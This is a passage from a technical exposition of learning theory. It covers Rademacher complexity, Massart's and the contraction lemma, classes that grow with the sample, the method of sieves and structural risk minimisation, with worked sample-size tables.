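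( exp(λaᵢ) + exp(−λaᵢ) ) / 2 ≤ exp( λ²aᵢ²/2 ).

One can check this inequality by comparing the power series of the two sides term by term. The product is therefore at most exp(λ²r²/2), so that exp(λμ) ≤ |A| exp(λ²r²/2). Taking logarithms gives

μ ≤ (ln |A|)/λ + λr²/2,

and the choice λ = √(2 ln |A|)/r yields μ ≤ r√(2 ln |A|). Dividing by n gives the lemma.

To apply it, list the n losses of each rule as a vector. Losses in [0,1] give vectors of length at most √n, so the lemma bounds Rad_S(F) by √(2 ln N/n). Centring improves this by a factor of two. Subtract 1/2 from every coordinate of every vector. All the correlations then change by the same quantity, (1/2n) Σ σᵢ, which has mean zero, so the complexity stays the same while the longest vector shrinks to √n/2. Hence

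Rad_n(F) ≤ √( ln N / (2n) ).

This is the same limit on the best coin's lead as before. Without centring, the sample requirement below would be about 70,000 instead of 25,400.

### What symmetrisation costs

Putting Massart's lemma into the bound on the excess risk, the excess risk is at most ε once

n ≥ ( √(2 ln N) + √(2 ln(2/δ)) )² / ε².

The table compares this with the three-part union bound for ε = δ = 0.05. The middle column is calculated without symmetrisation. It is based on the earlier bound on the average largest gap, √(ln N/(2n)), and uses McDiarmid's inequality only to turn that into a bound that holds with high probability. Figures are rounded to the nearest ten.

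| Number of rules N | Union bound | Average gap plus McDiarmid | Rademacher bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,360 | 8,370 | 16,550 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,450 | 11,430 | 25,430 |
| 10⁹ | 9,420 | 14,090 | 33,520 |
| 10¹² | 11,300 | 16,550 | 41,210 |

For a million rules, most of the difference between 7,450 and 25,430 comes from the factor of 2 that symmetrisation introduces. The rest arises because the union bound puts ln N and ln(2/δ) under one square root, whereas McDiarmid's inequality adds two separate square roots, which gives a larger total. As N grows, this second effect fades and the Rademacher requirement approaches four times that of the union bound.

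All three columns grow in proportion to ln N, so there is no reason to use Rademacher complexity for a finite class when the learner knows only the size of the class.

### Rules that behave alike on the data

Massart's lemma depends on the number of distinct loss vectors on the sample, not the number of rules. Two rules with the same losses on all n examples contribute one vector, so we can replace ln N in the bound on Rad_S(F) with ln N_S, where N_S is the number of distinct loss patterns that the class produces on S. For losses of 0 and 1, N_S is at most 2ⁿ even if the class is infinite, as Kakade and Tewari observe. When N_S = 2ⁿ, the bound is 0.589 and the actual complexity is 0.5, so the class must produce far fewer patterns for the bound to be useful. Many infinite classes produce far fewer, and the VC dimension, a later topic, describes them.

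The saving has to be large to outweigh the factor 2. For a class of a million rules, counting patterns requires fewer samples than the union bound only if the rules produce at most three distinct patterns. A larger class can produce more patterns and still need fewer samples than the union bound requires. For example, a spam filter with 400 on/off settings, each of which decides whether a certain phrase counts as suspicious, has 2⁴⁰⁰ configurations, about 10¹²⁰. The table gives the number of emails needed for ε = δ = 0.05 under several assumptions about how the settings act on the mail.

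| Bound and assumption | Emails needed |
|---|---|
| Union bound over all 2⁴⁰⁰ configurations | 69,800 |
| Rademacher bound, nothing known except N | 275,900 |
| Rademacher bound, only ten of the phrases ever occur | 16,600 |
| Rademacher bound, settings affect only one email in ten | 41,300 |

If only ten phrases ever occur, every sample produces at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 loss patterns. A learner who knew which ten could delete the other settings and apply the union bound to 1,024 rules, for which about 5,370 emails suffice. A learner who doesn't know can count the phrases that occur in the sample and use the bound with Rad_S(F). That bound has a wider margin, which raises the requirement to about 33,500 emails, still less than half of the 69,800.

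The hypotheses in the last row are similar in a different way. The settings affect only mail with attachments, a tenth of the total, and every configuration treats all other mail the same way. The number of distinct patterns may still be enormous, but they all agree on nine tenths of the sample. Centring on the common losses there, and on 1/2 elsewhere, shortens the longest vector by a factor of √10 and lowers the bound on the complexity by the same factor, which counting hypotheses or patterns would not show.

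### From predictors to losses

Many learners do not output a label directly. They compute a score, such as a weighted sum of word counts, and a loss function turns the score and the correct label into a number. It is usually easier to bound the complexity of the class of scores than that of the losses. The contraction lemma connects the two. If changing the score by some amount changes the loss by at most K times that amount, whatever the label, then

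Rad_S(losses) ≤ K · Rad_S(scores).

The proof replaces the losses by scores one example at a time. Fix all signs except the last, let φ be the loss on the last example as a function of the score, and write U(f) for the contribution of the other examples to the sum for a score function f. Averaging over the two values of the last sign gives

½ sup over f, g of [ U(f) + U(g) + φ(f(zₙ)) − φ(g(zₙ)) ].

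The two losses differ by at most K |f(zₙ) − g(zₙ)|. Dropping the absolute value doesn't change the supremum, because swapping f and g leaves U(f) + U(g) unchanged and reverses the sign of f(zₙ) − g(zₙ). This gives the average over the last sign with K·f(zₙ) in place of φ(f(zₙ)). Repeating this step for each of the other examples proves the lemma.

Linear scores are an example of where the lemma is useful. Let the score of x be the inner product of x with a weight vector w, where w has length at most B and every x has length at most R. For given signs, the largest correlation is B/n times the length of the vector Σ σᵢxᵢ. The cross terms average to zero, so the mean squared length of this vector is the sum of the squared lengths of the xᵢ, which is at most nR². The complexity of the scores is therefore at most BR/√n, as Bandeira and colleagues show. This bound holds even though the class is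 infinite, and it does not include the number of weights.

The 0–1 loss jumps between 0 and 1 as the score crosses zero, so no finite K works for it. We can bound it from above by a "ramp", a loss that is 1 for every wrong answer and falls linearly to 0 as the score moves to a distance γ, the margin, on the correct side. For the ramp, K is 1/γ, and the loss class has complexity at most BR/(γ√n). With BR/γ = 5 and n = 10,000, that is 0.05, which adds twice that, 0.10, to the bound on the error rate. If the classifier outputs the label +1 or −1 directly, no ramp is necessary, because Kakade and Tewari show that the complexity of the 0–1 losses is then exactly half that of the classifiers.

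### Estimating the complexity from one set of random labels

Rad_S(F) is defined as an average over all 2ⁿ sign sequences, but one sequence is usually enough to estimate it. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) prove this in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* with McDiarmid's inequality, now applied to the examples and the signs together. For the 0–1 loss, the estimate is 1/2 minus the lowest error rate that any rule in the class achieves when coin flips replace the labels. Changing one example and its coin flip moves the estimate by at most 1/n, so with probability at least 1 − δ it lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of Rad_n(F). For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, that margin is 0.014. If the best filter errs on 47% of 10,000 coin-flip labels, the estimate is 0.03, and the complexity contributes about 0.06 to the bound on the gap.

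Finding the rule that best fits the random labels requires the same minimisation that makes ERM hard, with no structure in the labels to guide the search. Bartlett and Mendelson call it hard for interesting function classes, and *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes the simulation as computationally demanding. An imperfect search also underestimates the complexity. Suppose the best filter errs on 45% of the random labels, but the algorithm stops at one that errs on 48%. The learner then estimates the complexity as 0.02 instead of 0.05, and the resulting bound on the gap is too small. The proof can account for a known optimisation error ρ in training, but ρ is usually unknown in this search.

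Bartlett and Mendelson avoid optimising over the full class by building complicated classes from simple ones. Enlarging a class cannot lower its complexity, and multiplying every function by c multiplies the complexity by |c|. The complexity of a class of sums is at most the sum of the complexities of the classes being added. The paper uses rules like these to bound the complexity of decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines.

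### Is a small complexity necessary?

So far a low complexity implies a small gap. The converse nearly holds too. If the complexity is large, some rule in the class has an empirical risk far from its true risk on a typical sample. In exact form,

Rad_n(F) ≤ 2 · E sup over h of | L(h) − L̂(h) | + 1/(2√n).

The proof runs symmetrisation backwards. It first subtracts the true mean L(h) from each loss, leaving the sum (1/n) Σ σᵢ(f(zᵢ) − L(h)). Replacing L(h) with a ghost loss f(z′ᵢ) cannot lower the expected supremum of this sum, by the same step that introduced the ghost sample. Swapping zᵢ and z′ᵢ wherever σᵢ is negative then removes the signs and leaves the expected supremum of L̂(h) − L̂′(h). Each of these two averages differs from L(h) by at most the largest discrepancy on its own sample, which gives the first term on the right. The subtracted part is L(h) times the average sign. After centring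 L(h) at 1/2, it contributes at most half the expected absolute value of that average, which is at most 1/(2√n).

Consequently, if Rad_n(F) stays above 0.2 for large n, the largest discrepancy is at least about 0.1 on average, so no proof can establish uniform convergence for that class and distribution. Because the bounds hold in both directions, *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) can state that Rademacher complexity "tightly controls" uniform convergence. The union bound has no such converse, because a class may contain 10¹²⁰ rules that all give the same labels. In that case ln N is 276, but every discrepancy is the same as that of a single rule.

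When the Rademacher complexity is large, uniform convergence fails over the whole class, but ERM may still do well if the rules it is likely to choose form a much smaller set. Local Rademacher complexity uses this by measuring only the rules with low error.

### Where the idea came from, and two definitions to keep apart

Probabilists had long used random signs to study suprema before anyone used them to measure a hypothesis class. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson credit this use to several authors, including Koltchinskii and, jointly, Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi. In *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, Koltchinskii suggested adding a penalty based on random signs to the training error when choosing among classes. He pointed out that the usual VC-dimension penalties are conservative upper bounds for his. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi also criticised distribution-free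 penalties as conservative in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, first presented in 2000. They also studied the maximal discrepancy, the largest difference between a rule's error rates on the first and second halves of the sample. A learner can compute it by running ERM with the labels of one half flipped.

Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000), in *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning*, report an early experiment in which Lozano compared the new Rademacher penalties with VC-based penalties and cross-validation. The learner had to decide how many intervals to use, and the Rademacher penalties did best. Two papers from 2002, one by Bartlett and Mendelson and the other by Koltchinskii and Panchenko, then gave the theory the form most textbooks now use. The second, *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, used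 symmetrisation and contraction to bound the error of classifiers built from many simpler ones.

These papers define the complexity differently. Bartlett and Mendelson multiply the sum by 2/n instead of 1/n and take its absolute value. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002) use 1/n with the absolute value. The table compares the conventions for losses and shows the value of the complexity under each for a class with a single rule whose loss is always 1.

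| Definition | Factor | Absolute value | Multiplier in the bound on the gap | Single loss equal to 1, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandeira and colleagues | 1/n | no | 2 | 0 |
| Koltchinskii and Panchenko; Sonoda and colleagues | 1/n | yes | 2 | 0.025 |
| Bartlett and Mendelson | 2/n | yes | 1 | 0.050 |

Taking the absolute value has the same effect as adding the negative of every function to the class. It is natural for bounding deviations in both directions, but it gives a single fixed function a positive complexity, and centring can change the value. It also weakens contraction. Bartlett and Mendelson's version has 2K in place of K and requires the function applied to the scores to be zero at zero. Koltchinskii and Panchenko's margin bound therefore multiplies the complexity of the scores by 4K, compared with 2K without the absolute value. Sonoda and colleagues keep both versions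 in their Lean code because the bounds for finite classes directly control only the version without the absolute value.

Bartlett and Mendelson's complexity includes a factor of 2, so putting it into a bound that already multiplies the complexity by 2 doubles the complexity term. For a large class, this nearly quadruples the number of samples the bound requires.

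## How fast may the class grow with the sample?

For a growing class, the finite-class bound holds with N_n in place of N. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(ĥ) − L(h\*) ≤ √( ln(2N_n/δ) / (2n) ) + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The second term always shrinks to zero. The first does so exactly when ln N_n / n tends to zero, so the class may grow faster than any power of n as long as ln N_n grows more slowly than n. Some schedules that meet this condition reach an excess risk of 0.05 after about 6,000 examples, and others only after 10⁸⁷.

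### An equation with n on both sides

For a fixed class, we found the sample requirement by solving the bound for n. With a growing class n also appears inside N_n, because each new example may bring new rules with it. Since (a + b)² is at most 2a² + 2b², the excess risk is at most ε whenever

n ≥ ( ln N_n + 2 ln(2/δ) ) / ε².

Suppose first that the class grows like a power of the sample size, N_n = n^k. Write A = k/ε². The condition is then n ≥ A ln n + 2 ln(2/δ)/ε², and the logarithm on the right has to go. A logarithm lies below each of its tangent lines, and the tangent at 2A gives

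ln n ≤ n/(2A) + ln(2A) − 1.

Multiplying by A turns A ln n into at most n/2 + A ln(2A). Half of n on the left pays for the n/2, and what remains is a condition with n on one side only:

n ≥ 2A ln(2A) + 4 ln(2/δ)/ε².

The requirement is therefore of order (k/ε²) ln(k/ε²). The original bound cannot give a smaller order, since the condition fails for every n below A ln A. But the formula's constants are larger than necessary. For k = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, it gives about 11,250 examples, whereas solving the original bound numerically gives 5,920.

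If the class grows much faster, as N_n = exp(n^a) with a between 0 and 1, the first term of the bound is roughly √(n^a/(2n)), which is of order n^(−(1−a)/2). Setting this term equal to ε gives a sample requirement of order ε^(−2/(1−a)). Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of examples by 2^(2/(1−a)), which is 4 for a fixed class, 16 for a = 1/2 and 256 for a = 3/4.

The last column of the table comes from the original bound, solved numerically for ε = δ = 0.05.

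| Size of the class N_n | Bound shrinks like | Order of the sample requirement | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (fixed) | n^(−1/2) | (ln N)/ε² | 7,450 |
| n | √(ln n / n) | (1/ε²) ln(1/ε²) | 5,920 |
| n¹⁰ | √(ln n / n) | (10/ε²) ln(10/ε²) | 30,000 |
| exp(n^(1/2)) | n^(−1/4) | ε⁻⁴ | 64,700 |
| exp(n^(3/4)) | n^(−1/8) | ε⁻⁸ | 1.6 billion |
| exp(n^(9/10)) | n^(−1/20) | ε⁻²⁰ | 10²³ |
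| exp(n/ln n) | 1/√(ln n) | exp(1/(2ε²)) | 10⁸⁷ |
| 2^(n/100) | does not vanish | none | never |

Polynomial growth of the class barely raises the sample requirement. With N_n = n¹⁰, the class contains about 10⁴⁵ rules by the time the learner has 30,000 examples, and the guarantee still holds. Sample size becomes a problem when ln N_n is a power of n. In the second row from the bottom, the bound does tend to zero, but the required sample is too large to collect.

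An old application of polynomial growth is the choice of k in the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new point by a majority vote among the k closest training examples. With n training examples there are only n possible values of k, so N_n = n. Devroye (1988), in *Automatic Pattern Recognition*, picked k by counting errors on m separate test examples. Given the training examples, the n candidate rules are fixed before the test examples arrive, so the finite-class argument applies with m in place of n. With a million training examples, and so a million values of k, 10,000 test examples keep the average loss from choosing k this way below 0.027. Devroye showed more generally that selection preserves consistency as long as m grows faster than ln N_n. He added that the loss is often negligible next to the gap between the candidates and the best possible predictor, which for most common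 rules shrinks far more slowly than 1/√n.

### When the logarithm keeps pace with the sample

If N_n = 2^(cn), the ratio ln N_n / n stays at c ln 2 and the bound never falls below √(c ln 2 / 2). For c = 1/1,000 this floor is 0.019, so a learner who can tolerate an excess risk of 0.05 may still get a guarantee, but more data will never bring the bound below 0.019.

For some classes this is only a weakness of the bound, but for others the excess risk really does not shrink to zero. Suppose that x is uniform between 0 and 1 and that the label is 1 with probability 0.6, regardless of x. The best rule always answers 1 and errs 40% of the time. The learner cuts the interval into n/10 equal cells and considers every rule that is constant on each cell, so N_n = 2^(n/10). ERM takes a majority vote in each cell, among about ten examples however large n is. With ties broken at random, the vote picks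 0 in about 27% of the cells. In those cells the error rate is 0.6 instead of 0.4, so the excess risk is about 0.053 at every sample size. The bound's floor here is 0.186, more than three times too high, but it correctly reflects that the excess risk does not vanish.

### Parameters stored in bits

Practitioners describe a model by its number of parameters, not by its number of rules. If a computer stores each of p_n parameters in b bits, the model has at most 2^(p_n b) different settings, so

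ln N_n ≤ p_n b ln 2.

This is an upper limit, because different settings may compute the same rule. The bound vanishes if p_n b / n tends to zero, that is, if the number of examples per stored bit grows without limit. With 32-bit parameters and ε = 0.05, the bound requires about 4,400 examples per parameter. Polynomial growth in N_n allows very few parameters. For example, the 10⁴⁵ rules in the third row of the table correspond to fewer than five 32-bit numbers.

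The table gives the number of examples for ε = δ = 0.05 at two levels of precision.

| Number of parameters p_n | 32 bits each | 8 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (fixed) | 4.55 million | 1.17 million |
| n^(1/2) | 20 million | 1.35 million |
| n^(2/3) | 87 billion | 1.4 billion |

Storing the parameters in a quarter of the bits cuts the sample requirement for a fixed model to about a quarter. When the number of parameters grows with n, the reduction is much larger, about fifteenfold for the square-root schedule and sixty-fourfold for the last one. This is because the model has fewer parameters at a smaller n, which lowers the requirement further.

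### One guarantee for every sample size

Each bound above holds for a single sample size n that the learner fixes in advance. A learner whose data keep arriving may want to retrain and compute a new guarantee each time. If each guarantee fails with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one fails can be far higher, and the argument does not rule out repeated failures as the sample grows.

The remedy is another union bound, this time over n. Give sample size n the failure probability

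δ_n = δ / (n(n+1)).

Since 1/(n(n+1)) equals 1/n − 1/(n+1), these probabilities add up to exactly δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, the following holds for every n at once:

L(ĥ) − L(h\*) ≤ √( [ln(2N_n/δ) + ln(n(n+1))] / (2n) ) + √( [ln(2/δ) + ln(n(n+1))] / (2n) ).

The samples can overlap because the union bound does not require independence. The classes also do not have to be related to one another, as long as the learner fixes the whole schedule beforehand.

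The extra term grows like 2 ln n, the same amount that multiplying the size of the class by n² would add. The condition on the schedule is unchanged, since the bound still vanishes whenever ln N_n / n tends to zero, but the sample requirement rises noticeably at moderate sizes. For a fixed class of a million rules and ε = δ = 0.05, the excess risk is at most 0.05 at every sample size from about 24,300 onward, compared with 7,450 for one sample size chosen in advance. Most of the increase comes from h\*, whose own term was small before. A learner who retrains only when the sample has doubled, at 2, 4, 8 and so on, can give the j-th occasion the probability δ/(j(j+1)), which shrinks much more slowly with n, and so has the guarantee at 16,384 examples.

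If ln N_n / n tends to zero, the same inequality gives almost-sure convergence, which means that the excess risk tends to zero along the whole sequence of growing samples with probability 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk stays below a sequence that tends to zero, so it tends to zero as well. The event that the excess risk tends to zero does not depend on δ, and its probability is at least 1 − δ for every positive δ, so it is 1. Textbooks usually prove this with the Borel–Cantelli lemma, which states that if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events occur.

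So far we have compared ĥ with h\*, the best rule in H_n. If the approximation error also tends to zero, the true risk of ĥ converges to that of the best possible predictor. For rules that are constant on K_n equal cells of an interval, this happens for any distribution of the data if K_n tends to infinity and K_n/n tends to zero, as when K_n = n^a with a strictly between 0 and 1. How fast the risk falls depends on a and on the distribution.

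### Balancing the two errors

Return to rules that are constant on K equal cells, with x uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose that the best label changes at two unknown points. The best such rule falls short of the best possible predictor only in the two cells that contain these points, and on at most half of each, so the approximation error is at most 1/K. Adding the earlier bound on the average estimation error, with N = 2^K, limits the average excess risk over the best possible predictor to

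√( K ln 2 / (2n) ) + 1/K.

Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives K_n = 2(n/ln 2)^(1/3), or about 2.26 n^(1/3). At this point the estimation error is twice the approximation error, and their sum is 3/K_n, or about 1.33 n^(−1/3).

| | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of cells K_n | 23 | 226 |
| Average number of examples per cell | 43 | 4,425 |
| Estimation error, at most | 0.0893 | 0.00885 |
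| Approximation error, at most | 0.0435 | 0.00442 |
| Total, at most | 0.133 | 0.0133 |

A thousand times as much data allows ten times as many cells and lowers the error tenfold. The class grows from 2²³ rules (about eight million) to 2²²⁶ (about 10⁶⁸).

The exponent 1/3 also follows without calculus. If K_n = n^a, the estimation error is of order n^(−(1−a)/2) and the approximation error is of order n^(−a). The larger error dominates, so the best a makes them equal, which gives a = 1/3.

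A small error in K has little effect on the total. Using twice the optimal number of cells raises the total by 11%, and using half raises it by 14%. Errors of a factor of ten matter more, and too few cells is worse than too many. A tenth of the optimal number makes the total 3.5 times as large, while ten times the optimal number makes it 2.1 times as large.

These figures come from balancing two upper bounds, and the K that minimises their sum need not minimise the actual risk. If the labels contain no noise, 1,000 examples can be enough for far more than 23 cells, because a single example reveals the label of a cell without a change point. In the earlier example, with changes at 1/3 and 2/3, the true risk is about 0.029 with 23 cells and under 0.01 with 200. Noisy labels remove most of this advantage, and a learner who does not know how noisy the labels are cannot rely on it.

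The constants also depend on the number of change points, which the learner does not know. With 200 change points instead of two, the approximation error is at most 100/K. The best choice for a million examples is then about 4,870 cells, with a total of 0.062, whereas the schedule designed for two change points would guarantee only 0.45. No schedule fixed in advance can be right for both cases, which is why one would want to choose the size from the data.

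### More than one input

With several inputs, the same balance gives an error that falls much more slowly as n grows. Nowak (2011), in *Lecture 25*, divides a d-dimensional cube into m cells of equal side. The class again has 2^m rules and an estimation error of order √(m/n). He assumes that the density of the inputs is bounded and that the boundary between the two labels passes through at most a constant times m^((d−1)/d) of the cells, as a smooth surface would. The approximation error is then of order m^(−1/d). The best m is of order n^(d/(d+2)), which gives a total error of order n^(−1/(d+2)).

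For d = 1 this is the n^(−1/3) found above. Reducing the error tenfold takes 10^(d+2) times as much data, which is 1,000 times for one input, 10,000 times for two and a trillion times for ten. The requirement rises with d because the surface crosses a larger share of the cells, an effect statisticians call the curse of dimensionality.

The curse of dimensionality comes from the assumption as much as from the method, since Nowak assumes nothing about the boundary except its size. Stronger assumptions can give better exponents if the class suits them. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) estimates a ratio of two densities with a sparse neural network whose size limits grow with n. The estimator's convergence rate depends on a smoothness parameter of the target, and the number of inputs can affect the rate only through that parameter. *Optimal Convergence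 Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves rates for ERM over deep networks with the hinge loss, a convex substitute for the 0–1 loss, and offers them as an explanation of why such networks do well on classification problems with many inputs.

### The method of sieves

Statisticians had already been growing the class with the sample, under the name "method of sieves". Ulf Grenander and co-workers at Brown University developed the method in the 1970s, according to the publisher's description reproduced by the bookseller Menrva Books, and Grenander set it out in his book *Abstract Inference* (1981). In *Aspects of Pattern Theory*, Grenander and McClure trace their interest to pattern analysis, where inferring the structure behind an observed pattern leads to estimation problems that cannot be described with a few parameters.

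The first difficulty was that the empirical risk sometimes had no minimiser. Geman and Hwang (1982), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation by the Method of Sieves*, give the example of estimating a probability density f from a sample by maximum likelihood, which is ERM with the loss −ln f(x). If every density is allowed, the likelihood has no maximum. Suppose the density is on the unit interval and constant on each of K equal cells. The likelihood is largest when the height of each cell is K times the fraction of the sample in that cell. Once the cells are so narrow that no two of the n examples share one, the n occupied cells all have height K/n, and the likelihood is (K/n)ⁿ. As K increases, the density becomes a row of spikes at the data points and the likelihood grows without limit.

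For a fixed K, the maximum exists and is an ordinary histogram. The method of sieves maximises over such a restricted set and relaxes the restriction as the sample grows. Geman and Hwang proved general consistency results for it.

The modern definition of a sieve is more explicit about the sets. In *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) define it as a sequence of function classes, each containing the one before, whose union comes arbitrarily close to every function in the full class. The estimator's empirical risk may exceed the minimum, but the excess must tend to zero as n grows. More data alone do not reduce this excess, so the search for a minimiser must become more accurate as the sample grows, while the class also gets larger.

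Two results from the mid-1990s connect sieves to ERM more closely. Shen and Wong (1994), in *Convergence Rate of Sieve Estimates*, found that the rate depends on the sieve's approximation error and on the means, variances and entropy of the loss differences near the target. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate all the loss differences to a given accuracy, and it has the same role here as ln N_n has for a finite class. They also found that when the full space is too large, optimising over all of it may miss the best possible rate, while a sieve typically does not have this problem. Restricting the class can therefore improve the estimate even where the unrestricted optimum exists.

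Lugosi and Zeger gave consistency conditions for ERM over growing classes in 1995. One of their results covers unbounded outcomes, where Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. Krzyzak, Linder and Lugosi (1996), in *Nonparametric Estimation and Classification Using Radial Basis Function Nets*, restate it for the squared error. If the largest discrepancy between empirical and true risk tends to zero for every distribution with bounded outcomes, then the estimation error of ERM tends to zero for every distribution whose outcomes have a finite mean square. A proof can therefore treat bounded outcomes and use this result to extend the conclusion.

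Economists adopted the method for models that theory only partly specifies. Chen (2007), in *Large Sample Sieve Estimation of Semi-Nonparametric Models*, gives an example from research on how long people stay unemployed. Theory may give the distribution of the duration for a person with known characteristics, up to a few parameters, but it does not give the distribution of the differences between people that no survey records. An analyst who assumes the wrong distribution for these differences gets inconsistent estimates of the parameters of interest. In 1984 Heckman and Singer instead used a sieve to estimate this distribution together with the parameters, and showed that the result was consistent. As in the cells example, Chen's general requirement is that the number of parameters must increase with the sample, but slowly.

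### Networks whose width grows with the data

Neural networks fit this scheme because their width can grow with the sample. Shen and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer of r_n units. They limit the sum of the absolute output weights to V_n and the size of the weights into each unit to M_n, and they let r_n, V_n and M_n grow with n. They credit consistency results for such sieves to Halbert White's 1989 and 1990 work, and add results on the estimator's large-sample distribution.

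They treat the network as a sieve, instead of as a model with a fixed list of parameters, because the parameters may have no unique true values. If one hidden unit generates the data and the learner fits two, the second can have output weight zero and any input weights, or the two can have the same input weights and split the output weight between them. All these settings compute the same function, so no amount of data can distinguish them, but the function itself can still be estimated consistently.

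Krzyzak and colleagues worked out how fast a network may grow when ERM trains it with the squared error. Their networks are weighted sums of k_n bumps, called radial basis functions, and b_n limits the sum of the squared weights. ERM is consistent if k_n and b_n tend to infinity while

k_n³ b_n² ln(k_n b_n) / n → 0.

The number of bumps must therefore grow more slowly than n^(1/3), although the parameter count alone would allow any rate slower than n/ln n. The difference comes from the range of the loss. The squared error of such a network can be as large as a multiple of k_n b_n, and the sample requirement grows with the square of the range, which contributes a factor of k_n² b_n². The entropy of the class contributes the remaining factor, k_n ln(k_n b_n).

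They also proved that for some smooth bump shapes, no training algorithm has a distribution-free guarantee. At every sample size, there is a distribution on which the error stays above the best possible by at least a fixed constant. Real-valued parameters can encode unlimited information, so limiting their number alone does not make the class small. Storing each parameter in b bits does limit the size of the class, and puts the factor b in its logarithm.

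The approach remains in use. In *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves*, a paper from 2026, the hidden weights are random, so the learner has to fit only the output weights. With d inputs, the approximation error of a network of width K_n falls like K_n^(−1/2−β/(d+1)), where a larger β means a target that is easier to approximate. The width in its convergence theorem is of order

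(n/ln n)^((d+1)/(2(β+d+1))),

which is always below √n. For d = 1 and β = 1 the exponent is 1/3, the same as for the cells, and for β = 3 it is 1/5. With a million examples, these exponents give about 42 and 9 units, before any constants. To follow the schedule, the learner has to know β before seeing the data.

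## What if the class size is chosen after seeing the data?

A learner who does not know the best number of cells in advance may try several sizes and keep the one that looks best. The bound for a growing class does not cover this procedure, because the class now depends on the data. A second union bound, over the sizes, restores the guarantee and loosens the bound only slightly.

### How trying several classes breaks the bound

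Suppose an analyst has 1,000 emails with coin-flip labels and 100 classes of 1,000 rules each, and the rules behave like independent coins. If the analyst picks one class before seeing the data, the union bound gives a margin of √(ln(1,000/0.05)/2,000) = 0.070. In only about 0.4% of samples does any rule in that class have a training error more than 0.070 below its true error, well within the allowed 5%.

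If the analyst instead fits all 100 classes, keeps the rule with the lowest training error, and reports the bound for that rule's class, the bound fails for about one sample in three. With 1,000 classes, it fails for about 98% of samples.

The error is in N, which should be 100,000 because the winning rule came from 100,000 candidates. The margin is then 0.085. Counting every rule in every class works well when the classes have similar sizes, but otherwise it makes the margins for small classes unnecessarily large. With 1,000 examples and any number of cells up to 1,000, the full list has almost 2¹⁰⁰¹ rules. Even a rule with ten cells then has a margin of 0.59, compared with 0.070 if only the ten-cell class were counted.

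Birgé and Massart (1998), in *Minimum contrast estimators on sieves*, faced the same problem when estimating a density with a number of terms chosen using the sample. A bound on the average error is enough when the number of terms is fixed, but for a number chosen using the sample they needed exponentially small failure probabilities, which they could add up over every possible choice.

### A second union bound, over the classes

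List the classes as H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, with N_k rules in H_k, and give each class a weight w_k so that the weights sum to at most one. Seldin describes δ as a confidence budget. Class k receives the share w_kδ, and each of its rules receives w_kδ/N_k. All the shares together add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, for every k and every h in H_k,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( [ln N_k + ln(1/w_k) + ln(1/δ)] / (2n) ).

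Choosing the class from the data adds ln(1/w_k) to the log-cardinality term. The weights w_k = 6/(π²k²) sum to one and make this addition 2 ln k + 0.50. In the cells example, where N_k = 2^k, it adds 5.1 to a log-cardinality term of 6.9 at ten cells, and 14.3 to a term of 693 at 1,000 cells.

Seldin points out that these weights decrease almost as slowly as an infinite list allows. Weights of 1/k would give a penalty of only ln k, but their sum is infinite. Weights that decrease faster can give larger penalties. At k = 100, the penalty is 69 for weights of 2^(−k), compared with 9.7 for the weights above.

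### Structural risk minimisation

Vapnik and Chervonenkis turned this bound into a learning procedure in 1974, under the name structural risk minimisation. It has four steps:

1. Before seeing the data, fix the list of classes, the weights and δ.
2. In each class H_k, find the empirical risk minimiser ĥ_k.
3. Score it by its training error plus a penalty, L̂(ĥ_k) + pen(k), where pen(k) = √( ln(2N_k/(w_kδ)) / (2n) ).
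4. Output the ĥ_k with the lowest score.

The list may be infinite, but if the penalties increase with k, the search can stop once the penalty alone exceeds the best score so far, because training error is never negative.

Let ĥ be the output and k̂ the index of its class. The penalty uses half of δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ/2 the bound holds for every rule in every class. Then, for any k,

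L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + pen(k̂) ≤ L̂(ĥ_k) + pen(k) ≤ L̂(h\*_k) + pen(k),

where h\*_k is the rule in H_k with the lowest true risk. The second inequality holds because ĥ has the lowest score, and the third because ĥ_k has the lowest training error in its class.

It remains to replace L̂(h\*_k) with L(h\*_k). Take the k for which L(h\*_k) + pen(k) is smallest. Neither term depends on the sample, so this k and its h\*_k are fixed before the draw, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to that one rule with the other half of δ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

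L(ĥ) ≤ min over k of [ L(h\*_k) + pen(k) ] + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The comparison side needs no union bound over classes, although the learner never finds out which class gives the minimum.

The table applies this to the cells example with a million examples and δ = 0.05. It gives upper bounds on the excess risk over the best possible predictor when the best label changes at two points or at 200.

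| How the learner sets the number of cells | Two change points | 200 change points |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance at 226 | 0.0147 | 0.453 |
| Fixed in advance at 4,870 | 0.0427 | 0.0630 |
| Structural risk minimisation | 0.0150 | 0.0631 |

Structural risk minimisation comes within 0.0003 of the better fixed choice in both cases.

### A weight for every hypothesis

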